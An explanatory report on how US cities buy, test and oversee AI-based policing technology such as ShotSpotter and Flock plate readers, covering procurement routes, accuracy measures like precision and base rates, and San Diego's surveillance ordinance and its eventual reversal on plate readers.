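# How cities buy, test and judge AI policing and security technology

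## What cities buy and how a city purchase works

City governments in the United States usually buy or lease policing technology from private companies rather than build their own. They can now get microphones that locate gunfire, cameras that read licence plates, software that forecasts crime, drones, patrol robots and weapons scanners. Much of this equipment contains artificial intelligence, but the rules for buying it are mostly older than the technology. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that AI goes through procedures that cities wrote for all kinds of goods and services.

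In September 2025, for example, police staff in Sacramento, California, asked the city council to keep ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection service the city had used since 2015, for five more years at a total of $2,654,445. In their report, City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), they also asked the council to suspend competitive bidding. Staff had found one rival with a similar product, and expected it to need about three months of corrections from the police before it worked reliably. As evidence of ShotSpotter's value, they reported that it had produced 4,136 alerts between 2020 and 2024, only 607 of which came with a call from a resident. The other 3,529 may have been shootings that nobody reported, though some may have been fireworks.

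### How the products work

SoundThinking, ShotSpotter's vendor (the company that sells or leases the technology), describes the system in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The company installs 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. Each sensor filters out traffic and wind and picks out sudden, sharp sounds. It sends the company's servers a description of each sound (strength, duration, how fast it rises and fades) with the exact time and angle of arrival. If at least three sensors register the same bang, software works out where it came from by comparing the arrival times. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a sensor 340 metres farther from the gun registers the shot a second later.

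That step is geometry and needs no machine learning. Next, a machine-learning classifier, which the company trains on a large store of recorded gunfire and other bangs, discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire. An employee in a review centre then studies each remaining recording and decides whether to alert the police. SoundThinking says the alert typically goes out within about 45 seconds.

Sacramento's staff preferred ShotSpotter partly because it included a human check, while the rival product relied on AI alone. It is hard to say how much the check adds. The company told the Associated Press in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the machine more than 90% of the time, according to a story in the Arizona Daily Star. In the same story, Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, warned that people under such time pressure are more likely to make mistakes. Under the Sacramento agreement,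 reviewers who are uncertain about a sound still send it to officers, labeled "probable gunfire".

The system also generally cannot detect shots fired indoors or through a silencer, and fireworks, backfiring cars or helicopters can set off a false report, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*. The agency puts the price at $65,000 to $85,000 per square mile. Sacramento's quote was about $68,000 per square mile per year.

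A plate reader is a camera that photographs passing vehicles and uses machine learning to turn the image of each licence plate into text. Machine learning can also sort vehicles by appearance, so an officer can search for a car without knowing its plate. Ordinary database software then compares each plate with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles, alerts officers to a match, and keeps the other scans for later searches. Berkeley, California, runs about 52 of these cameras and keeps the records for 30 days, according to the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026).

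Predictive policing software uses mostly past police records to rank places, or in some products people, by their forecast risk of crime. Some products use machine learning and others use a fixed statistical formula. SoundThinking's ResourceRouter directs officers to a spot within their beat, often for 15 minutes, on the theory that a short visit deters crime there for hours.

Patrol robots drive around a site on wheels and send video to a human guard. Berkeley wants drones that launch from a fixed dock when a call comes in and may reach the scene before any officer, as well as portable drones that a trained pilot flies manually. Both robots and drones use machine learning mainly to recognise obstacles, people and vehicles in the camera image. Conventional software streams the video and logs the flight.

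Weapons scanners are the newest kind of metal detector. SoundThinking's version, SafePointe, consists of two metal posts up to eight feet apart, with magnetic sensors, a 3D camera and a processor that runs an AI model. A traditional metal detector sounds whenever metal disturbs its field beyond a set level. People walk through SafePointe without stopping or emptying their pockets, so the model has to distinguish a gun from everything else they carry.

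*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) explains for local governments why the machine-learning parts of these products pose a special problem for buyers. Programmers write the rules of conventional software and usually know how an input leads to an output. A machine-learning model gets its rules from a process that adjusts them until they perform well on a set of examples, and often even its developers cannot understand the result. So a city cannot tell by inspecting a gunshot classifier whether it will work on the city's own streets. The city has to test the classifier or rely on somebody else's test.

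### The steps of a purchase

A competitive purchase starts with a written statement of need. Berkeley's police chose a drone vendor without a written list of requirements, after informal talks with other cities and presentations by companies, according to *Proposed Memorandum to City Council re “Surveillance Technology Procurement”* (Wilson, 2026), a draft by the vice-chair of the city's Police Accountability Board. The resulting proposal would have put plate readers, cameras and drones under one contract with Flock Safety, a large plate reader vendor. In May 2026 the council rejected it and told the city manager to hold an open competition, according to a statement by Mayor Adena Ishii in SamSearch's *Berkeley City Council Launches RFP for Future Public Safety Technology Services*.

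In July, Berkeley's finance department issued a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for competing offers. The RFP covered 52 plate readers, 16 fixed camera sites and two drone docks. Vendors had until 20 July to send questions and until 18 August to send offers, with the price in a separate file. In a plain invitation to bid, the lowest qualifying price normally wins, but Berkeley told vendors that it would also weigh other factors, though price was very important. Redwood City, also in California, issued a 46-page RFP for its 25 plate readers the same summer, although its contract with Flock would have renewed automatically, according to Redwood City Pulse's *Redwood City seeks license plate reader proposals amid renewed public opposition* (2026).

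A committee then scores the offers. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees could each grade every proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. Cities have mostly reused their criteria for ordinary software, such as security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. Evaluators typically did not ask whether the product gives right answers, because buyers of ordinary software assume it does what its programmers intended.

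The city and the winning vendor negotiate a contract, and each side usually brings a template from its lawyers. One city that was struggling to reach its AI vendor discovered that the contract entitled it to five support calls. Cities also had to sign before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, so some employees later regretted terms they had negotiated before the harm became apparent.

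Approval comes next, and in some cities it is hard to get. Detroit's council renewed its $2.1 million ShotSpotter contract in June 2026 by five votes to four, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Elsewhere a contract needs no council vote. Sacramento's council received its agreement on 9 September 2025, after the 15 June start date stated in the text.

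After that, someone has to manage the contract, usually for years. New York's police check ShotSpotter's invoices, tell the company about shootings the system missed, and can claim a credit if it misses too many, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. By June 2023 the police had paid the company $45.4 million.

### Who controls what

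The police department usually starts the purchase and describes the need. Once the system is running, the department also holds most of the data that would show whether it works, an advantage over everyone else on this list.

The purchasing office runs the competition and in some cities also awards the contract. In Chicago the chief procurement officer makes the award, and the city council can press for a decision but can't sign the contract itself. SoundThinking told its shareholders in April 2026 that Chicago had finished evaluating offers for gunshot detection. In November the council was still waiting, and gave the officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, as Lum reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

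IT staff review security and compatibility, and in a few places they have recently begun to review AI risks. Their power depends heavily on the city. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues requires every department to request an IT review before buying software, while police in another could buy technology without consulting IT.

The council controls the budget and may vote on individual contracts. In Sacramento, two thirds of the council must agree to suspend bidding, and staff must normally publish any agreement above $1 million ten days before the vote. A council may also approve a technology without voting on the vendor. Wilson writes that Berkeley's council approved plate readers in July 2023, and that the police then appear to have signed with Flock without a separate council decision.

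City auditors review purchases afterwards and make recommendations. New York's auditor is the comptroller, the city's elected financial officer. The city's police agreed with two of the comptroller's five recommendations on ShotSpotter, rejected one and took no clear position on the other two.

An advisory board, which reviews surveillance technology and makes recommendations to the council, has even less leverage. Berkeley's board sent the council three memos in March 2026. A month later, by Wilson's account, the board did not know whether anyone had addressed them, and the council had moved its next vote forward by about four weeks without formally notifying the board. The council eventually ordered the kind of competition that Wilson's draft argued for. Outside reviewers tend to have a more secure role in cities with a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires public review and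 council approval before police acquire such technology.

### False alarms, missed incidents and the base rate

All of these people will sooner or later read that a product is "90% accurate". An invented example shows how little that may settle. Suppose that a district has 100 outdoor shootings in a year and 2,000 other loud bangs, mostly fireworks and backfiring cars. A gunshot detection system produces these results:

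| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other bang | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Total | 290 | 1,810 | 2,100 |

The 10 shootings without an alert are missed incidents, and the 200 alerts without a shooting are false alarms. Recall, the share of real shootings that the system catches, is 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90 of 290, or 31%. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the system catches nine in ten shootings, even though more than two-thirds of the alerts that officers answer are false alarms.

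The cause is the base rate, the share of all the candidate events that are real. Here it is 100 of 2,100, just under 5%. The system errs on only one harmless bang in ten, but harmless bangs are so common that these errors outnumber the shootings. If *r* is recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In a district with 20 shootings and the same 2,000 bangs, the same equipment's precision falls to 18 of 218, about 8%. A city that relies on another city's results therefore needs to know how much gunfire and other noise that city had.

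On real streets, nobody can fill in the whole table. The New York City Comptroller found that the city's police answered 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), dismissed 47 as unfounded (5%), and lacked the evidence to confirm a shot in the other 771. The police object to using the confirmed-shooting rate of 13% as a measure of performance, partly because later investigation may confirm more cases. Their objection is reasonable, since a shot into the air may leave no evidence. Precision that month could have been anywhere from 13% to 95%, depending on how many of the other 771 were real gunshots.

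During the same months, ShotSpotter was beating its contractual target of 90% in all five boroughs. The formula for that target divides the number of alerts by the alerts plus the shootings the system missed. It counts every alert as a success, even if no one fired a gun. In the invented district, it would yield 290 of 300, or 97%, and extra false alarms would raise the score.

Recall is hard to measure for a different reason. It requires a list of real shootings that does not come from the system itself. Researchers in Durham, North Carolina, used shootings that wounded or killed someone. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) counts 52 of these during the city's limited trial of the system, and ShotSpotter alerts for 26 of them. Recall was therefore 50% for these shootings, which are a small part of all gunfire. The researchers could not estimate how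 many alerts were false.

Neither figure can be calculated from Sacramento's 607 calls among 4,136 alerts. The presence or absence of a call does not prove whether someone fired a gun, and the count leaves out every shooting that produced no alert.

A city may also want to know whether the technology reduced crime, and detection figures don't measure that. Suppose shootings in the invented district fall from 100 to 80 in the year after installation. The city needs a comparison area, a similar place without the technology, to estimate what would have happened anyway. If shootings there fell from 100 to 85, the best estimate is that the technology prevented 5 shootings, because the district's total would have fallen by 15 without it. This estimate holds only if shootings in the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They might not have, because cities tend to put sensors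 where shootings have recently been worst, and after an unusually bad year the number often falls whatever the city buys.

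## Choosing between bids, exemptions, gifts and free trials

Berkeley and Redwood City both put their license plate readers out to open competition in 2026. Cities can lawfully get the same equipment in other ways, and the method they choose largely determines who reviews a purchase before it goes ahead. Most of the checks apply only above a set price. In Cleveland, Ohio, a purchase above $50,000 needs approval from the Board of Control, which is made up of members of the mayor's cabinet, according to the City of Cleveland's *Division of Purchases & Supplies*. Most contracts of that size also need the city council's consent. Officials can avoid some of these checks if the price is low or zero, if another government has already held a competition, or if an earlier approval still counts.

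### Buying with and without a competition

Any city can issue a full request for proposals (RFP), and large purchases usually require one, but the process is slow. Detroit's police asked for nine more months of ShotSpotter while they reviewed offers from several vendors. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that many city employees find competitive solicitations inefficient and cumbersome, and use other routes to buy AI.

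A sole-source purchase is lawful when only one supplier can meet the need. Bidding would then take months and bring in a single offer. Detroit's police chief told council members that ShotSpotter had been the only such technology when the city started, but that others were now available, according to *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026). A sole-source claim can therefore go out of date, and the department that wants the product often makes the claim. Cleveland's administration planned in 2025 to replace ShotSpotter with a similar product from Flock. Mike Polensek, who chairs the council's safety committee, objected that the city had not asked anyone else for a proposal. The administration paused the plan after his objection and protests from residents, Signal Cleveland reported.

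A city without competing offers has little to compare the price with, and the vendor knows this. The city can still negotiate the contract and hold a public vote. Sacramento's council, for example, had to vote on suspending competitive bidding for ShotSpotter.

In a cooperative purchase, a city buys under a contract that another government or a purchasing group has already negotiated. This is lawful if the city's own rules permit it and the original contract is open to other buyers. It saves months, and may get a small city a better price than it could negotiate alone. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate these "piggyback" contracts to add their own terms. A city that buys plate readers this way may end up with another city's rules on who can search the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against police surveillance,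 argues that vendors use cooperative agreements to get around competitive bidding. The agreements do bypass bidding in the second city, although the first buyer may have run a thorough competition.

### Small purchases and the seven-city study

City employees can usually use a government purchasing card to buy anything below a certain price, which varies by city. They don't have to seek competing offers, and the purchasing office may never learn of the purchase.

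The study by Johnson and colleagues is the closest look so far at how AI gets into cities by this and other side routes. They interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, for 60 to 90 minutes each and 23 hours in total. They began with professional contacts and asked each one to introduce others. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part, all anonymously. Each employee described their job, talked through an example purchase of AI and discussed what made such purchases hard. Two researchers labeled the themes in each transcript and resolved their disagreements. The team also compared the interviews with the cities' purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies.

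The employees described many ways that cities acquired AI without a solicitation. Some tools were cheap enough to buy with a purchasing card; one city's trial of a generative AI tool cost $5. Others were free to anyone, like ChatGPT, or were donated by a company, a foundation or a university project. Vendors also added AI features to software already under contract. When employees bought with a card or took a free tool, the city accepted the vendor's terms of use as they stood. One employee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues there said it had.

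A procurement director told the researchers that price thresholds exist to "triage risk", so that staff spend their time on the most expensive projects. Thresholds work well for goods like office chairs, where a city that buys badly loses roughly what it paid, but the possible harm from software has little to do with its price. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and an IT director worried that such a tool could expose residents' information or confidential city business.

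Cities handled small purchases differently. The same IT director said that below a five-figure limit there was little oversight or even knowledge of what departments bought. In another city, anything involving a company, including donations, went through a central review.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI outside the formal process. Their interviews make this plausible, but they did not count purchases, so they cannot establish the share. They acknowledge that their sample leans towards large cities and leaves out vendors and residents. Ten of the 19 employees they interviewed worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and only three in cities of under 200,000.

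None of the 19 worked for a police department, although the technologies they discussed included plate readers and gunshot detection. The purchasing card probably matters less for the police than for other departments, because police equipment tends to be expensive. A year of ShotSpotter for one square mile would exceed Cleveland's $50,000 limit. Officials who want to skip a step when buying products at that price need a different exemption.

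### Renewing under an older approval: ShotSpotter in Cleveland

A city can usually renew a contract without a new competition if the original contract or a general law allows it. Officials like renewals because the equipment is already in place and officers know how to use it. A renewal can also keep a technology in use for years after the last public decision about it.

Cleveland's council first authorised gunshot detection in 2019, for what the city called a "limited pilot project" area. In October 2022, after weeks of public argument, it approved an expansion costing about $2.75 million and required an independent evaluation costing the city up to $150,000, according to Signal Cleveland (2023). In a city-funded evaluation, researchers at Cleveland State University found that the alerts were largely accurate, but that most led police to no evidence, victim or witness, and that the system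 gave an understaffed force more top-priority calls.

Cleveland's ShotSpotter contract was due to expire on 8 April 2026, News 5 Cleveland reported. That afternoon the Board of Control approved another year for up to $853,340, which is 17 times the price at which a contract normally goes to the council. The meeting ran from 3:04 to 3:08 p.m., according to the minutes (City of Cleveland, 2026), and also dealt with a roofing project and two land sales. All 13 directors present voted for the ShotSpotter resolution without discussion.

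The administration relied on *§ 181.102 Authorization to Purchase Software or Other Licenses* of the city code. Once the council has authorised a director to acquire a software system, the director may sign further licence agreements to "expand, enhance, implement or maintain" it. The Board of Control sets the price. The provision doesn't limit the price or the number of renewals, but the money must come from the annual budget, which gives the council some control. Directors cannot use the provision to buy new software, or services that would significantly expand what the original software did. The city's finance director judges whether a service would do so.

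It is debatable whether ShotSpotter falls under this provision. Signal Cleveland pointed out that the service depends on microphones around the city and on the company's human reviewers, and that no council member raised this at the hearing that followed. The Board of Control's resolution described the 2020 contract as one for "professional services and equipment". The administration's best answer is probably that the provision also covers "other licenses" and related professional services, and that the new agreement was for licences and maintenance.

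At the hearing on 22 April, Public Safety Director Wayne Drummond told Polensek that he should have come to Polensek and the council president, and that it would not happen again. His department maintained that the renewal was legal, and he noted that the Board of Control meets in public, according to Cleveland Scene. Citizen Portal's *Cleveland safety director extends ShotSpotter software contract for one year* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, reports that he wanted to avoid a gap in coverage while the city prepared an RFP. A gap would have mattered if the alerts were helping victims. But officials know a contract's end date when they sign it, so they could have gone to the council months earlier.

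The next renewal went differently. In May, after pressure from council members and activists, Mayor Justin Bibb chose to ask the council to extend the city's contract for Flock plate readers, Axios reported in *Cleveland's Flock fight heads to city council* (2026). Bibb (2026) wrote to the council's leaders that he could have gone through the Board of Control instead. He also warned that a lapse would slow investigations of violent crime and stop the alerts that help officers recover stolen cars.

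He asked for a year, but in July the city extended its Flock contract for six months and promised guardrails, over the opposition of six council members (Richmond, 2026, *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails*). By then there was evidence that immigration authorities had accessed the cameras without the city's knowledge. Flock was the more controversial product, so the purchasing route alone may not explain the shorter term. Still, ShotSpotter got its full year in April, and the Board of Control left any further conditions to the city's law director.

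### Federal grants

A federal grant for equipment does not by itself exempt a city from purchasing rules. But it tends to avoid an argument over money, because the police department can apply to the federal government instead of asking the city council for funds and explaining what they are for.

In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, a study of three cities, law professor Catherine Crump (2016) totaled the awards from the largest grant programs that can pay for police surveillance equipment. Between 2003 and 2014, the State Homeland Security Program awarded $9.9 billion and the Urban Areas Security Initiative $8.4 billion. The Justice Department's main grant program for local justice systems gave out nearly $3.8 billion over the same years. These sums also cover training and many other kinds of equipment, and few programs record how much goes to surveillance. The Justice Department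 published some counts for its 2012 program year, when 113 state and local governments used its grants to buy plate readers and 371 used them to buy video observation equipment.

Crump found that none of the statutes or regulations behind the grants in the three cities she studied required local elected officials to take part in the decision. In Seattle, the council had authorised the police chief to accept about $3.6 million to train first responders for terrorist attacks and similar threats. The ordinance did not mention drones, but in 2010 the police spent about $82,500 of the grant, a little over 2%, on a small drone that could fly for around ten minutes. Council members learned about it from the news two years later, after EFF had sued the Federal Aviation Administration for its records on drone flights.

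Crump herself doubted that this drone was much of a threat to civil liberties or much use to the police. But the reaction was so hostile that the mayor ended the program, and in 2013 the council passed an ordinance requiring city agencies to get its approval before deploying surveillance equipment. The police might have kept the drone if they had asked first.

She chose Seattle, Oakland and San Diego because journalists or campaigners had already exposed a purchase in each city, leaving plenty of records. Her cases show how a council can approve a grant without understanding what it will buy, but she is clear that they cannot prove what causes this, and they give little indication of how often it happens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (2021) noted that federal rules still did not require police to tell local representatives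 what they were buying with federal money.

Federal agencies could set such conditions. The Department of Housing and Urban Development banned automated surveillance in future crime grants after a backlash over misuse of earlier ones, according to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI rules in federal grant notices. Conditions work best when an agency sets them in advance, because agencies rarely take money back afterwards.

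A grant can also leave a city with recurring costs. EFF reported in 2026 that Sumner, Washington, used $50,000 of grant money for the first year of a Flock system and then owed about $39,000 a year. Over the first five years, the city would pay about $156,000 of its own money, about three times the grant money.

### Gifts: Palantir in New Orleans

Local law determines whether officials can accept a gift without a vote. They usually have an obvious reason to accept, since the city gets something it would otherwise have to pay for or do without.

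Palantir, a data analysis company, gave the New Orleans police its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift, and the police used it to decide where to send officers. The city council would have had to debate and approve a purchase, but the city did not treat gifts as purchases, so the agreement did not have to go to the council. Johnson and colleagues write that council members and other key officials did not know the partnership existed. The public learned of it in 2018, and civil rights groups then warned that the software might be racially biased. A hearing could have considered that question before the police started using the software.

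Donors may also give money, or buy equipment through a police foundation, a private charity that supports a department. The billionaire Chris Larsen donated $9.4 million for the San Francisco police's Real-Time Investigation Center, which brings together several surveillance systems, according to EFF. The public may not be able to get a foundation's records. In Atlanta, a court case established that the police foundation must follow public records law for some of what it does and buys for the police.

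### Free trials: Flock Nova in San Diego

A free trial usually falls below every price threshold, so in many places a police department can start one without asking anyone. Trials are also a cheap way for vendors to win customers. EFF calls this the "pilot loophole": by the time the bill arrives, officers depend on the system, and the council is deciding whether to take it away.

In December 2025 San Diego's police signed up for a one-year pilot of Flock Nova, a platform for searching video, emergency calls, police records and other police data in one place. The first year was free and each year after that would cost $230,000, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which cites a contract obtained through a public records request. Residents and council members were questioning the city's Flock license plate readers at the time.

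San Diego has a surveillance ordinance, but Nova went to neither the advisory board nor the council. Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew, who oversees surveillance reviews for the police, told Axios that Nova was exempt because it analyses data from technology the city had already approved. The police made that judgment themselves. The board found out about the contract from Axios's reporter. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," said its chair, Tim Blood, who added that the board has no say in what counts as surveillance technology.

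The exemption makes sense for, say, a new program that plays back footage from approved cameras, but it fits Nova less well. Under the contract, officers would also have had access to data from other law enforcement agencies and to "open source intelligence", which is information from public sources. Neither comes from San Diego's own approved equipment. Even where every source is approved, officers may learn things about a person by combining sources that they would not learn from any single one.

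The police say they never activated Nova because they lacked the resources, and that they no longer plan to use it. If so, the contract did residents no harm. But the people who wanted the product also decided whether anyone else should review it, and the board might not have heard of it without a records request.

Vendors sometimes offer free use after a city has refused to pay. According to EFF, police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided against funding ShotSpotter, which cost $90,000 a year and gave frequent false alarms, but kept using it when the company provided it for free. Austin, Texas, however, let its Flock pilot expire in July 2025.

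### The case for flexible routes

Sending everything through a full RFP would be a mistake. The staff time needed to run a competition for a $5 trial would cost far more than the trial. Reviewers who must examine every subscription will also have less time for a citywide camera network. Short extensions can keep a useful service running while a city looks at alternatives.

Free trials are especially useful with AI because a city can see how a system performs on its own streets before committing to pay for it. Denver's police have been trying out drones from two competing vendors, Flock and Skydio, and the city could learn more from this than from two written proposals. EFF objects that trials like these often start without a proper policy on how police may use the equipment, but a city can write one and still hold the trial.

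These exemptions are a problem because they often remove oversight as well as bidding. A city has good reason not to seek rival offers for something free, but the price has no bearing on whether its council should know that the police are using predictive software. Three of the seven cities studied by Johnson and colleagues had begun to separate the two questions by setting up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, which they could also apply to free and cheap tools.

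The people who run such a review need the power to stop a purchase. In one city with a mandatory review, a vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", and the official in charge refused the purchase. In other cities the reviewers lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

The table gives the usual effect of each route. Local rules can restore any of the missing checks.

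| Route | Rival offers | Negotiated terms | Council vote | Review outside the department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RFP | Yes | Yes | Required in some cities | Usually |
| Sole-source purchase | Skipped | Yes, with less leverage | Varies; required in Sacramento | Varies |
| Cooperative purchase | Only in the original competition | Often skipped | Varies | Varies |
| Purchase below a price threshold | Skipped | Skipped; vendor's terms apply | Usually skipped | Often skipped |
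| Renewal under an older approval | Skipped | Possible | Skipped for ShotSpotter in Cleveland | Cabinet only in Cleveland |
| Federal grant | Depends on how the city buys | Depends on how the city buys | May cover the grant but not the equipment, as in Seattle | Varies |
| Gift | Skipped | Varies | Skipped in New Orleans | Varies |
| Free trial | Usually skipped | Varies | Skipped in San Diego | Advisory board skipped in San Diego |

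## Consulting the public and winning approval

San Diego's police could sign up for Flock Nova without a public review because they judged it exempt from the city's surveillance ordinance. Products the ordinance covers go through a long public procedure, which the council used in November 2026 to shut down the city's plate readers, three years after approving them.

San Diego's Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance grew out of an earlier purchase. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which its Sustainability Department had pitched as a source of traffic and parking data. The police took more than a year to realise that some 3,000 streetlights had cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group that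 campaigned against the plate readers. In 2018 officers began using the footage to solve crimes. Residents asked who had access to it, and by late summer 2020 the cameras were off. The council passed the ordinance two years later.

### The steps of an approval

San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), which amended the law, covers devices and software that collect or analyse information about identifiable people or groups. Its examples include plate readers, gunshot detectors and crime-forecasting software.

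In San Diego, a department first drafts a use policy and presents it to the public. The city's ordinance requires at least one meeting in every council district where the department will use the technology. The police typically hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites, each with an officer to answer questions, as Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew explained in Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

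Comments from the meetings go into an impact report. The report must also estimate the full cost, explain why each alternative is inadequate, and describe how the product has performed elsewhere, including failures and abuses. The department must also list the data the product will use and the "logic or algorithm" that processes it. If the product uses machine learning, the vendor may be the only one who can supply the logic or algorithm.

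The use policy sets out what officers may use the technology for, who can see the data, how long the city keeps it, who else may receive it and what happens to people who break the rules. The policy becomes legally enforceable once the council adopts it.

Both documents go to the city's volunteer Privacy Advisory Board before the department asks any vendor for a proposal. This lets the board weigh in before staff have settled on a product and have a reason to defend it. The board can recommend approval, recommend changes, object or take no position. If it does not act within 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice.

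The council's Public Safety Committee hears the proposal next, and then the full council votes. To approve it, the council has to conclude that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the use will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. Because the council makes these judgements itself, a majority that wants a product will rarely find the test hard to pass.

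Every February the department reports on the past year, including costs, complaints, data sharing and any violations of the policy. The board comments, and the council decides whether to keep, change or withdraw its approval.

The ordinance requires staff to get the council's approval even to accept a grant or donation for surveillance technology, or to acquire it for free. In an emergency they can use an unapproved product, but they must report this immediately and stop when the emergency ends. The ordinance still leaves a gap, because after the council has adopted a use policy, the city can sign contracts without further public review unless a contract would expand what the technology can do.

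Anyone the city has surveilled in violation of the ordinance can sue for at least $1,000. They must first notify the city, which has 30 days to correct the violation and can use the correction as a defence. A court can award a successful plaintiff no more than $15,000 in lawyers' fees, which may cover little of the cost of a case about a complicated database.

### Laws that require a vote and laws that require disclosure

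San Diego worked from a model law by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Under the model, police may not acquire or use surveillance technology until elected officials have held a public hearing and voted to allow it. Seattle passed its first ordinance after its drone affair, then adopted a stronger one similar to the model in 2017. Oakland followed in 2018. A separate California law requires police to seek approval for military equipment.

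New York City requires its police to disclose surveillance technology but does not put the technology to a council vote. Under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, the police must publish a draft impact and use policy at least 90 days before they start using a new technology. The public has 45 days to comment, after which the police publish a final version. The police can go ahead however critical the comments are. The city's Department of Investigation audits their compliance with the act.

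Disclosure is quicker than council approval, and council members who dislike what they read can still cut the budget or pass a new law. But the police can proceed unless a majority votes to stop them, whereas a law like San Diego's requires them to win a majority first. The approval requirement also covers equipment the city already owned when the ordinance took effect. If the council takes up such a technology and has not authorised it within four meetings, the city must stop using it until the council does.

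### San Diego keeps its plate readers

San Diego police proposed plate readers and new streetlight cameras to the city council at the same time. The council approved their use at an initial 500 locations on 1 August 2023, according to the San Diego Police Department (2023). The Privacy Advisory Board had recommended rejecting the plate reader policy, according to DSA San Diego, a political group that campaigns against the cameras. In November the council approved the contract. The streetlight company Ubicquia was the main vendor, and Flock supplied the plate readers as its subcontractor.

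Tamrat reported that other agencies searched San Diego's data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation early in the installation, between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. Police and the mayor blamed a configuration error.

In its budget for the year from July 2025, the council made continued use of the plate readers depend on the annual review, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, an article on the city's own news site. The board went first. In San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), dated 5 November, it advised the council to stop using plate readers until the police had done four things:

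- obtain a written statement from Flock that it had followed the use policy and had not shared data or suffered a breach beyond what the police had already reported;
- have a qualified person review Flock's security audits regularly;
- summarise residents' complaints properly and respond to them;
- write down which duties belonged to the police and which to the city's IT department.

The second item came from the discovery that an outside auditor's report Flock had given the city covered security but not privacy, and that nobody at the city appeared to be reading such reports. The board also disliked that the contract was only an addendum to the one for streetlights, and wanted a separate agreement that spelled out Flock's duties.

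The board did not dismiss plate readers as useless, but it found their benefits hard to weigh against the risks because the city had little historical data to compare with. For example, the police had reported that plate readers assisted with 11 homicide investigations, and the board asked how many homicides there were in a year.

KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that a week later the Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to disregard the board's recommendation. The ordinance allowed this, because it requires the council to consider the board's advice before approving a technology but leaves the decision to the council.

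On 9 December the full council considered 54 police technologies in one meeting. It approved 52 of them unanimously, including SWAT robots and vehicle trackers. The streetlight cameras passed by six votes to two and the plate readers by five to three. Comment and discussion lasted nearly six hours, an average of less than seven minutes per technology, and much of that time went to plate readers. A council that reviews this many products at once can look closely at only the few that people come to complain about.

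Most speakers opposed the plate readers, many because they feared that federal immigration authorities would get the data. Police Chief Scott Wahl called the early breach an honest mistake that the department's own auditing had caught, according to the Times of San Diego. Councilmember Raul Campillo argued that the use policy protected data better than almost anyone in the room protected their own phone. His colleague Sean Elo-Rivera responded to the police assurances by saying that officials should not tell residents they are safe when they can't guarantee it.

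The consultation produced changes, although residents and the board did not manage to change the decision to keep the cameras. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*, and Wahl said they had expanded audits, improved public reporting and tightened the rules on sharing data. The board confirmed that the police had worked closely with it to improve the annual report.

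### The council reverses itself

About five months before the final vote, a council majority again chose to continue the contract. Opposition then grew, and in September 2026 the local ACLU foundation sued the city and its police over the cameras. In October Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for plate readers several times, withdrew his support. He said many people feared the cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a KPBS report. The same month, the council's budget committee voted to end the contract.

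The scandal broke on 12 November. McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim*, reported that the police had used plate readers to investigate one of their own officers, who was suspected of a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. In August 2025 internal affairs investigators had the database searched for his personal car and for hers, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026). The department searched for the woman's car, although some coverage gave the impression that the officer himself had tracked her.

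The search did not show the two cars near each other. Location data from the officer's patrol car later showed that it had been at her home. Investigators could apparently have answered their question with data from the city's own vehicle, without looking up a domestic violence victim's movements.

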